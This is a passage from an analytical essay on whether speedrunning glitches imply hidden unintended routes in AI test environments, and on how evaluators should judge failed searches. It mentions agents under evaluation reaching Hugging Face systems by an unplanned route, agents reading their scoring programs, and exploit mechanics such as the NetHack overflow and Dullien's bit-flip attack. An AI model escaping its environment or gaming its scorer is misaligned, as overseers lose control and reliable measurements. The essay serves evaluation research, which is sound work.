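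To simplify the search, the script changed the inputs only on every fifth frame. PICO-8 has six buttons, which gives 64 combinations. A 60-frame attempt allows about 10^108 input lists if the buttons can change on every frame, but about 5 × 10^21 if they can change 12 times. The shortcut also excludes any trick that needs two different inputs within five frames.

The third system could step forwards and backwards one frame at a time and looked for game states it had not seen before. Cook and colleagues tried it on three other PICO-8 games, where it generated and played random runs. They report no new glitches from any of the three systems, and the search rediscovered only one known glitch, the spike jump.

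Cook and colleagues acknowledge that rediscovering a trick is not the same as glitch hunting. To find another way across the pit, they would have to stop the search from using the spike jump, which is hard because the jump can appear with many different timings and with useless inputs mixed in. They suggest rewarding only runs faster than the known trick, or using levels nobody knows how to beat.

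Game-playing AI found few glitches over the years because researchers often restrict an agent's actions to sensible moves or rebuild the game for their experiments. A series of PAC-MAN competitions used a rebuilt version without the original's kill screen. Another competition, based on Super Mario Bros., let agents act 25 times a second, too slowly for tricks that depend on a single frame of the original.

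Automated search has improved a speedrun without finding a glitch. Groß and colleagues describe how the speedrunner JaV used a genetic algorithm, a relative of the evolution strategy, to choose the order of checkpoints in the racing game TrackMania Nations Forever. This led to better leaderboard times, but the program only ordered checkpoints that the designers had told players to visit.

### Language models that edit a run

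Language models can work directly on a list of inputs. *SpeedrunBench*, a 2026 preprint by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, tested more than ten models on ten games. In some of the tests, the agent never sees the screen. It edits a complete list of button presses, a program replays the list, and the agent learns either the frame on which the run reached the goal or that the run failed. It usually gets 200 turns to improve the result.

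In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started from an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. from 2003. After 200 turns, it had saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second. People had already beaten the 2003 run by about 20 seconds. In another test, an agent merged two other nearly optimal runs into one that was 26 frames faster than the better of the two. The researchers don't report a new glitch from either test.

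In SuperTux, an open-source platform game, most agents found much faster runs when they were not given one to start from. When eleven agents started with the same slow run of 9,498 frames, the best of them cut it to 8,412. Without a starting run, three agents never finished the level, but the other eight finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. Fujinuma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an agent with a working run makes small improvements to it and keeps its route. The same could happen to a searcher who starts from the designers' route through a test environment.

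Letting agents test up to 200 versions per turn changed results more than switching models did. In Super Mario Land, this let an agent using GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, come close to the human record for the first level.

Training data makes successes in famous games harder to interpret. The best improvement was 24.4% in Pokémon but 5.9% in Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game. Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models' training data included material about popular games. An agent that performs a published glitch may therefore be reproducing a method from its training data.

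### The search for a new console glitch

As of October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI system finding a console glitch that was new to speedrunners. The closest earlier case is the Q\*bert bug, but its novelty is disputed and the goal was a high score.

At least one source, Play4Me's *AI Speedrunning Tools Are Here and the Community Is Divided* (2026), claims that an AI tool has found previously unknown sequence breaks in "two classic platformers". Nobody else seems to have confirmed this. To check such a find, players would need the input list, a replay on the original game and someone who knows the community's existing tricks.

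The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence about what current models could do, because few researchers seem to have tried. Cook and colleagues describe speedrunning as "largely untouched" by game AI research. A real find could also go unnoticed in a small community's chat.

The closest case from 2026 is in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) used GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue, an AI model, to look for bugs in version 5 of the game. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game at any moment.

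The flaw involves the width of the player's text window. Above 32,767 columns, the width wraps round to a negative number, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. A player could crash the game on demand by widening the window to 65,529 columns and back. If the crash came while the game was saving a move between levels, the recovered game would have the item the player had just dropped both on the floor and in the player's pack.

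Thacker reproduced the whole sequence on the main public NetHack server. The developers fixed the flaw, then fixed a way around that fix, and credited him with the report. His run still reached the top of the server's leaderboard for that version, with 29,926,212 points. This is much better confirmation than Play4Me offers, although NetHack is not a console game and a high score is not the same as reaching the game's ending.

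The model had some human help. A year earlier, Thacker's friend Demo, an experienced NetHack player who uses bugs he has found to break the game at an annual tournament, had asked whether the window's width and height could cause trouble. Demo had suspected the right part of the program, and the model found both the crash and a way to exploit it. In The Lost Levels, different people took those two steps.

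### Flaws in long-established software

AI systems have a clearer record of finding new flaws outside games. On 26 March 2026, the maintainers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, published a warning about a flaw that let an outsider run code in the system's core over a network. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) quotes the credit line as "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic develops the Claude models.

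Three days later, Calif, a security firm, asked Claude to turn the warning into a working attack. This took about eight hours. Claude was working for about four of them, and the person in charge was away for much of that time. Claude produced two attacks by different methods, and both worked on the first try. The maintainers' warning and the working attacks independently confirm that the flaw was real. Calif believes this was the first time an AI had both found and exploited a flaw of this kind.

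Calif also used Claude to look for flaws in Vim and Emacs, two text editors that programmers have used for decades. Calif told Claude that somebody had reported a flaw in Vim that could run an attacker's code when a user opened a file, and asked Claude to find it. Claude did, and Vim's maintainers fixed it immediately. In a similar search, Claude also found a flaw in Emacs, which Calif reported to the Emacs maintainers.

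All three programs are more than thirty years old, and many people have read their source code. But the flaws may be newer than the programs, since maintainers keep adding and changing code, and a program's age doesn't show how carefully anyone had checked the faulty parts. These cases are strong evidence that an AI can find real flaws in well-known programs, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws that decades of review have missed. By contrast, every flaw in the program on a 1985 cartridge has been there since the cartridge went on sale.

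Game developers have begun to worry about similar searches of their own code. GamesBeat's *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* reports that Fiedler used a Claude model to review his code and now urges other game programmers to fix security flaws in theirs before someone exploits them. His warning is more about attacks on modern games than faster routes through old ones.

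### How these finds compare with glitch hunting

Many of the faults are of the same kind. The NetHack flaw and the faulty search in The Lost Levels both lead to an out-of-bounds write, as would the Q\*bert bug if ChildOfCv is right. The evidence is also similar, because other people can check the result without trusting the finder's explanation. A speedrunner replays an input list on a console, and a security researcher runs the attack on an unmodified copy of the program.

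A security researcher can report a flaw as soon as it gives an outsider some control, even if nobody has used it, but a speedrunner still has to turn a flaw into a route to the ending, which took months in Super Mario Bros. The number of flaws that AI systems have found in other software therefore doesn't show how often those systems could complete such a route.

A search that rewards only score or speed would also have difficulty finding that route. Steps such as unlocking the second quest take time without visibly bringing the ending closer, so a program that kept only faster runs would discard them. The players kept going because they could see from the game's code and memory that the processor had jumped outside the program. A tester could make an automated search use the same signal by rewarding any such jump.

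A language-model agent could in principle follow such clues through a disassembly, as players do, and test each idea in an emulator. That would combine the code-reading that worked in NetHack with the easy resets that tool-assisted speedrunners use. Nobody has published a result for this combination on a classic console game, so how far an agent would get is unknown.

In the NetHack and text editor cases, a person chose the program and asked the model to look for flaws. In July 2026, however, agents under evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a route the evaluators had not planned for, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

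## Does the evidence carry over to other environments?

The Hugging Face incident shows that one test environment had a way out that its makers had not planned for, but not that the next one will. The games support some claims about other environments more strongly than they support the rest, so it helps to consider four claims separately. An environment here means a program with a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal.

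| Claim about an environment | What the games show | What must also be true elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it has at least one hidden route | Players found unintended routes in small, fixed programs that many people had already studied | The program has similar flaws, and permitted actions can turn one of them into a way to the goal |
| Abundance: it has many hidden routes | New routes kept appearing for decades and used different flaws | The program is large or varied enough to have several unrelated flaws that lead to the goal |
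| Discovery: a capable searcher would find one | Players with save states, memory viewers and disassemblies turned small oddities into complete routes | The searcher has comparable tools, knowledge and time |
| Weak evidence: a failed search says little about whether a route exists | Many people thought code execution in Super Mario Bros. was impossible, and they were wrong | The new search has gaps of its own |

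A route could exist that no searcher would find, for example because it starts with one particular 40-digit number. Even in an environment with no hidden routes, a failed search can be weak evidence that there are none if the searcher would probably have missed one.

The history in the middle column is fairly well established. People who disagree about what the games mean for other environments mostly disagree about the right column.

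### Walls that are only bits

The essayist Gwern makes the most ambitious argument that hidden routes exist in other environments. His essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* treats hacking, speedrunning, burglary and stage magic as versions of one activity, ignoring the usual picture of a system and working with its actual parts. A burglar may ignore a hotel room's door and lock and cut through a thin wall with a cheap knife. Similarly, the walls, speed limits and fixed order of levels that a player sees in a game are only bits in the console's memory.

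Gwern's argument starts from the properties people rely on, such as "wall" or "permission". An explanation of these properties in terms of smaller parts must eventually reach parts that don't have them, just as an explanation of colour must end with atoms that have no colour. At that level, the bits no longer express any permission. He concludes that unintended paths "must exist unless carefully engineered away".

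Gwern's premises describe the known glitches well. In Super Mario 64, for example, a locked door is only a few collision tests along Mario's path. But parts can lack a property and still be arranged so that the whole always has it. A single water molecule has no temperature, yet a kettle boils reliably. A hidden route therefore exists only if the permitted actions can reach some arrangement of bits that breaks the rule, and that depends on the program.

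*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal version of the idea, in which exploits arise when the running program violates an abstraction its author relied on. A particular program may or may not do this.

Some writers defend a weaker claim. The game scholar Scully-Blaker quotes Salen's 2002 remark that the makers of games and similar systems "can never fully anticipate how the rules will play out". This is a reason to expect surprises, but most surprises don't lead to the end of the game.

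Other papers claim more than they prove. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) argues that unintended computation is inevitable in one kind of software that encrypts internet traffic. It identifies pieces of code that could serve as memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops, and argues informally that an attacker could combine them into any computation. The paper acknowledges that it only sketches the proofs of its theorems. Even a full proof would not show that the attacker could use that computation to reach a particular goal.

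### Normal use and deliberate pressure

Jay Bailey makes a narrower argument in a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Bailey distinguishes between a bug-free program, which has no bugs in normal operation, and a secure one, which has none even when someone deliberately pushes it towards specific states chosen to cause them. Bailey recommends two speedrunning videos to people who underestimate this difference, and suggests that speedrunning glitches give a feel for what even a relatively weak general AI might do when it optimises hard for a goal.

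The games support this distinction. In the code-execution run of Ocarina of Time, a player who faced a random direction when putting down the rock would get that step right about once in 1,500 attempts, even with everything else in place. Ordinary testing could go on for years without reaching that state.

So if a search consisted mostly of normal play, its failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists. Bailey's distinction implies only that normal use would rarely reveal a route in another program's narrow states, not that those states contain one.

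Karnofsky draws a more modest analogy between speedrunning and science. He describes speedrunners as obsessives who work together to push a frontier slightly further and expect someone else to pass them soon. They submit their work to judges, who publish it only if it beats the previous best. He guesses that some tool-assisted runs took more work than the games themselves. He argues that scientists also look obsessively for odd edge cases that serve a goal, and that the results can look like magic, as with nuclear power and space travel.

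The analogy between speedrunners and scientists mainly supports the claim about discovery, because it shows how a patient community can reach results that no casual user would. But scientists aren't looking for mistakes in nature, since nobody wrote a specification that nature could fail to meet. The analogy therefore gives no reason to think that a particular program contains a mistake.

### Are the famous games unusually breakable?

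Speedrunners choose which games to play, and writers choose which runs to describe. Both probably prefer games that break in spectacular ways. If so, hidden routes are less common in ordinary programs than the known cases suggest.

Games also tend to keep running after an error, whereas a banking program that stopped with an error message at the first impossible value would block many potential routes.

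However, a popular game has more known routes partly because more people have looked for them. An obscure game with the same flaws would have just as many routes, but nobody would have found them. The flaws also look ordinary, since most of the Mario glitches fit categories that security engineers use for other software.

In a fair test, equally skilled people would search randomly chosen games for the same number of hours each, and the results would include the failures. Nobody appears to have done this. Without such a test, the games show that hidden routes can go undiscovered for a long time in programs of this kind, but they don't provide a rate that can be applied to other software.

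Gwern himself doubts that much carries over from one game to another. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, he asks why results in mathematics keep being useful elsewhere when results in speedrunning don't. He answers that games are large and highly specific, so there is "hardly any far transfer" between them. Integer overflows will appear in the next game too, but in different places, and they may be useless to a speedrunner.

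That is a little too strong for closely related games, such as The Lost Levels and Super Mario Bros., but it seems about right for unrelated programs. There, a searcher can carry over a list of suspicions, such as leftover values and unchecked sums, but has to work out again where to look.

The forum post *Speedrun ruiner research idea* proposes a tool that would monitor the memory of any game for signs of a glitch, such as a sudden jump in position, and block the glitch. The same methods might then protect the environments in which developers train AI systems by trial and error. The post gives a 25% chance that someone could build the general tool for games and a 50% chance that its methods would transfer well to AI training. If the second estimate assumes that the tool works, the chance of both is 12.5%.

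The author had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, so these figures are rough guesses. The author finds the analogy useful but still doubts that a solution would carry over. The post also claims that every system ever trained this way exploited flaws in its environment until people fixed them, which goes far beyond the published cases.

### What memory protection would prevent

Many modern computers, unlike the old consoles, can prevent data from being run as code. This protection would stop the jump to the controller inputs in Ocarina of Time and The Lost Levels, so the most dramatic evidence from the games depends partly on old hardware.

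Much of the other evidence doesn't depend on a lack of memory protection. A programmer could make the mistakes behind the Deku Tree wrong warp and the rabbit trick on any computer. Flaws of time and state, the largest class of Mario glitches, have no special connection to memory protection either.

Some routes don't need a programming error. O'Reilly's *Sequence-Break Quake* explains that speedrunners of Quake, a first-person shooter for the PC, sometimes skip a section by using a weakness in the level's design rather than by exploiting the game's engine.

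A game can also treat data as code through scripts, which its engine interprets as instructions. *Not All Exploits Are Bad* describes a fault called script stack underflow, which speedrunners use to warp to a game's final mission. A stack is a list from which a program removes the newest item first, and an underflow happens when the program removes more items than it stored. Because the processor handles a script only as data, a ban on running data as machine code doesn't protect the script from this kind of fault.

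Modern systems have added new places where flaws can occur. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) examines platforms that pass the output of one processing stage to the next. Two stages can each be correct and still allow unintended computation when a developer connects them, because the second accepts the first one's output without checking it. The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. is a small version of this. Unlike a cartridge from 1985, these platforms also keep gaining features.

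Memory protection makes it harder for a player to turn a single flaw into complete control of the machine, but it does little to prevent sequence breaks and wrong warps.

### Knowledge from outside the game

A commenter on Jay Bailey's LessWrong post rejected the comparison with AI. They found the glitches amusing but "fundamentally based on out-of-game knowledge about the structure of the game". Speedrunners can study the program from outside, but an AI in the real world could not study the world that way. The commenter thought the comparison would work only if our world were a simulation and the AI somehow escaped from it.

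The reply was that evolutionary methods and deep reinforcement learning are famous for finding glitches from inside a game, without any model of how it works. Chess endgame databases were also given as an example.

The Q\*bert program, which saw only the screen and the score, is a good example of what the answer describes. Gwern's explanation for cases like this is that simple optimisers perform badly at first because they have no picture of the system, but for the same reason they never rule out an action as impossible.

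The chess example is weaker. An endgame database lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Some of its winning lines look absurd even to experts, but a computer works them out from the complete rules, and every move is legal. The databases show that search without understanding can surprise people, but not that it finds flaws.

Players saw the crashes in The Lost Levels and Dodongo's Cavern on screen, but they turned them into routes by studying the games' memory and code. A searcher who only plays the game can find short tricks with visible effects, but the long routes through state that the screen doesn't show have required that outside knowledge.

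The commenter's objection therefore weakens the claim that searchers can find hidden routes when they can't see the code. It doesn't affect the claim that such routes exist, because a route's existence doesn't depend on anyone seeing how it works.

An agent in a software environment can often open files and run commands, so it may be able to read the program that scores its work, much as a speedrunner reads a disassembly. If it can, the knowledge that the commenter calls out-of-game is inside the environment. The objection is stronger for an agent that acts in the physical world, because it would have to learn the rules by experiment, as scientists do in Karnofsky's analogy.

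### Routes too slow or too precise to matter

Many unintended routes make no practical difference. Some are too slow, like the 12-hour build-up in Super Mario 64 and code execution in Super Mario Bros. According to *Not All Exploits Are Bad*, the script underflow gives the fastest run of its game but requires such precision that only a few runners attempt it.

Speedrunners ignore a route that is 20 seconds slower, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can reach the goal without doing the task has to count it. Precise inputs are often hard for people but not for programs, which can replay a file that specifies the right buttons on the right frame. An agent that types commands may not need exact timing at all.

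The objection is stronger when the environment sets limits. A test that stops after an hour excludes a 12-hour route, and a limit on the number of actions excludes any route that needs more. Randomness can also spoil a precise route, as the disk system's different power-on states do for the Super Mario Bros. run. An evaluator can use such limits deliberately, but they don't remove the flaw, so the route may become usable again if someone later gives the agent more time.

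### Three hard cases

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden route, so if it counts as a nontrivial environment, not every nontrivial environment has one. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, which gives at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. A computer can check them all in a moment and establish that the rules allow nothing unexpected.

If the claim excludes tic-tac-toe as trivial, it needs a definition of "nontrivial" other than "contains a hidden route". The answer also depends on what counts as part of the environment. Suppose the player chooses a square by typing a number from 1 to 9, and the program doesn't check the input. If the player types 10, the program might write past the end of the memory that holds the board, which is the same kind of error as in the firebar code of The Lost Levels. The rules of tic-tac-toe would still be sound, but the environment would include a faulty program.

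**Verified software.** The second case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and separates programs from one another). The seL4 project has a machine-checked proof that, on certain processors, the compiled program does what its specification describes "and nothing more". If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out whole classes of common programming errors.

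seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The hardware must work correctly, and so must the parts of the kernel written in assembly language, about 340 lines on ARM processors. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that run at startup. It assumes that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. Its guarantee that secrets don't leak excludes timing, which an attacker might use by measuring how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing and on a version for several processor cores.

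Formal proofs have a further limit that better hardware wouldn't remove. A proof can show that a program follows its specification, but the specification may itself permit an unintended route. The project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, if a designer puts a ledge too low, a perfectly verified game engine will let the player jump onto it and skip half the level.

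So seL4 is strong evidence that a useful program can be free of whole classes of flaws, but weaker evidence that a complete environment with a goal written in ordinary language can be free of hidden routes.

The third case comes from computer security. Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, starts with the machine a programmer intended to build, which has a fixed set of allowed states. The real program imitates that machine on a general computer, which can be in many more states. Dullien calls the ones that have no meaning in the intended design weird states. If the program keeps running in a weird state, its normal operations become instructions that an attacker can combine by choosing inputs. He calls the result a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks a security rule.

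Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends the right password receives the secret, and the server then deletes the pair. An attacker should have no better chance of getting someone else's secret than by guessing the password. Dullien lets the attacker stop the program once, at any moment, and flip a single bit of memory anywhere except in seven protected cells.

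One version of the server uses linked lists. Each entry takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker first stores and removes some pairs so that one of the attacker's own entries ends up directly before the victim's. Then the attacker flips a bit that moves one of the stored addresses forward by one cell, so the program reads the attacker's entry from the wrong starting point:

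| Cell | What it was meant to hold | How the program reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Address of the next entry | Secret |
| 9 | Victim's password | Address of the next entry |
| 10 | Victim's secret | Not part of this entry |

The attacker now sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The program finds a match, prints cell 8 and marks the three cells as free by writing 12, the address of the next free entry, into the third cell. That cell holds the victim's password, so the password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

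The other version keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches them one by one, so it has no stored addresses for an attacker to change. Dullien lists five things a flipped bit can do there: change one digit of a password, change one digit of a secret, create two entries with the same password, turn a secret into zero, or turn a password into zero. He proves that an attacker without the bit flip could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra steps. The flip therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses at a password with about 4.3 billion possible values, which have a roughly 1 in 430,000 chance of success.

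Two of the five changes still put the array version into a weird state. This is a glitch by any reasonable definition, but it never helps the attacker. Dullien could prove this, whereas a speedrunner may only suspect that a harmless glitch will always stay harmless.

The proof covers only one flipped bit and assumes that the program is secure without the flip. Dullien gives the attacker the fault, whereas players of a game have to cause it themselves through permitted inputs. In notes on a talk by Dullien, Durusau describes the proof as mostly a routine check of every possible weird transition, for a program "several orders of magnitude" less complicated than most software.

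The array version is also a problem for Gwern's exception for careful engineering. It resists the bit flip because it is a plainer program with no addresses to corrupt, not because anyone hardened it against attack. Simplicity can sometimes substitute for careful engineering, although confirming this took a careful proof.

Dullien still concludes that, given enough time for the attacker to prepare, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule", and that a program can become exploitable with far less complexity than people expect. A pair of linked lists was enough to make one exploitable, and a console game is much more complicated. The processor never left the programmer's own code in either version, so a defence that only keeps it there would not have stopped the attack.

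The universal claim is therefore false if it covers everything more complicated than tic-tac-toe. It is reasonable to expect a hidden route in a large program that nobody has verified, but the games and Dullien's proof don't guarantee one.

### One route or many

Dullien thinks a single flaw probably allows infinitely many exploits that reach the same goal by different means. If each list of inputs counts as a hidden route, the existence of one route usually implies that there are many, but the claim that routes are abundant is much harder to support if only separate flaws are counted.

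Ocarina of Time provides the best evidence for abundance in this stricter sense. Players have used four different faults to change its route: the bottle glitch, the cutscene number, the pointer to a missing rock and the overflow in Dodongo's Cavern. But it is a large game with an exceptionally active community, and other games may have few routes even if they have many flaws.

Closing one route can leave others open. Removing bricks from the arcade version of Super Mario Bros. didn't keep players out of the Minus World. Dullien criticizes security measures that block only one method of attack for the same reason. He compares them to banning a single expression in a programming language, since an attacker can usually find another way to write the same thing and then reuse it. He prefers measures that detect corrupted memory and stop the program at once, whatever the attacker was trying to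 do.

### What a failed search supports

Let d be the chance that a search would have found a hidden route if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the odds that a route exists change by this rule:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d)

The table shows the result for two people, one who began with a 50% belief that a route existed and one who began with 90%:

| Chance that the search would have found a route (d) | Belief after failure, starting at 50% | Belief after failure, starting at 90% |
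|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a hidden route unless d is large. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can check every board, so d is 100% and a failed search proves that none exists. For a large program, nobody knows d, and the history of Super Mario Bros. suggests that people can badly overestimate it.

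Security experts make the same mistake. Dullien's examples are flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, and random bit flips in memory chips. In each case, many specialists were convinced that attackers couldn't exploit the fault, and attackers or researchers later proved them wrong. He suggests that such judgements are hard partly because each flaw in effect gives the attacker a new computer that nobody has programmed before, and the expert has to show that no harmful program for it exists.

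An evaluator whose search finds nothing can report that these searchers, with these tools, found no route in the time they had. The evaluator can also predict that similar searchers would probably fail in a similar amount of time. Unless the search was complete or comes with a proof, the result doesn't support the claim that no route exists. It gives even less support to a claim about an agent with better tools or more access than the searchers had.

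An evaluator can estimate d by planting some routes. If searchers who don't know about them find three out of ten, d is around 30% for routes of that kind. Cook and colleagues ran a simple check of this sort when they tested whether their script could rediscover the spike jump. But an evaluator can plant only routes that somebody has thought of, so d is probably lower for unexpected ones.

The other details of the search belong in the report too, because a reader can't judge d without them. They include:

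- the number of hours and attempts, and how many people or agents took part
- whether the searchers could save and restore the environment, and from which points they started
- whether they could read the source code, the memory and the scoring program
- which parts of the system they left out
- what they would have counted as a find, and any crash or strange result they could not explain

Unexplained results are worth including even when they led nowhere. Gwern argues that one small anomaly can mean someone's whole picture of a system is wrong. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers had treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence of safety because the flights succeeded. Dannyb's crash in Dodongo's Cavern remained an unexplained anomaly for seven years.

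The list of assumptions behind the seL4 proofs is a useful model for reporting a failed search. The project argues that stating the assumptions is a strength, because a reader can examine a few specific conditions instead of many thousands of lines of code. A report on a failed search could state in a few sentences, for example, that two people with the source code and save states searched for 80 hours, that they did not examine the network connection, and that they could not explain two crashes.

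The report should also give the date of the search. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that people will soon find many serious flaws in real software by pointing an AI agent at the source code and asking for them. If that is even partly right, a failed search with last year's tools is weak evidence of what an agent could find in the same environment this year.
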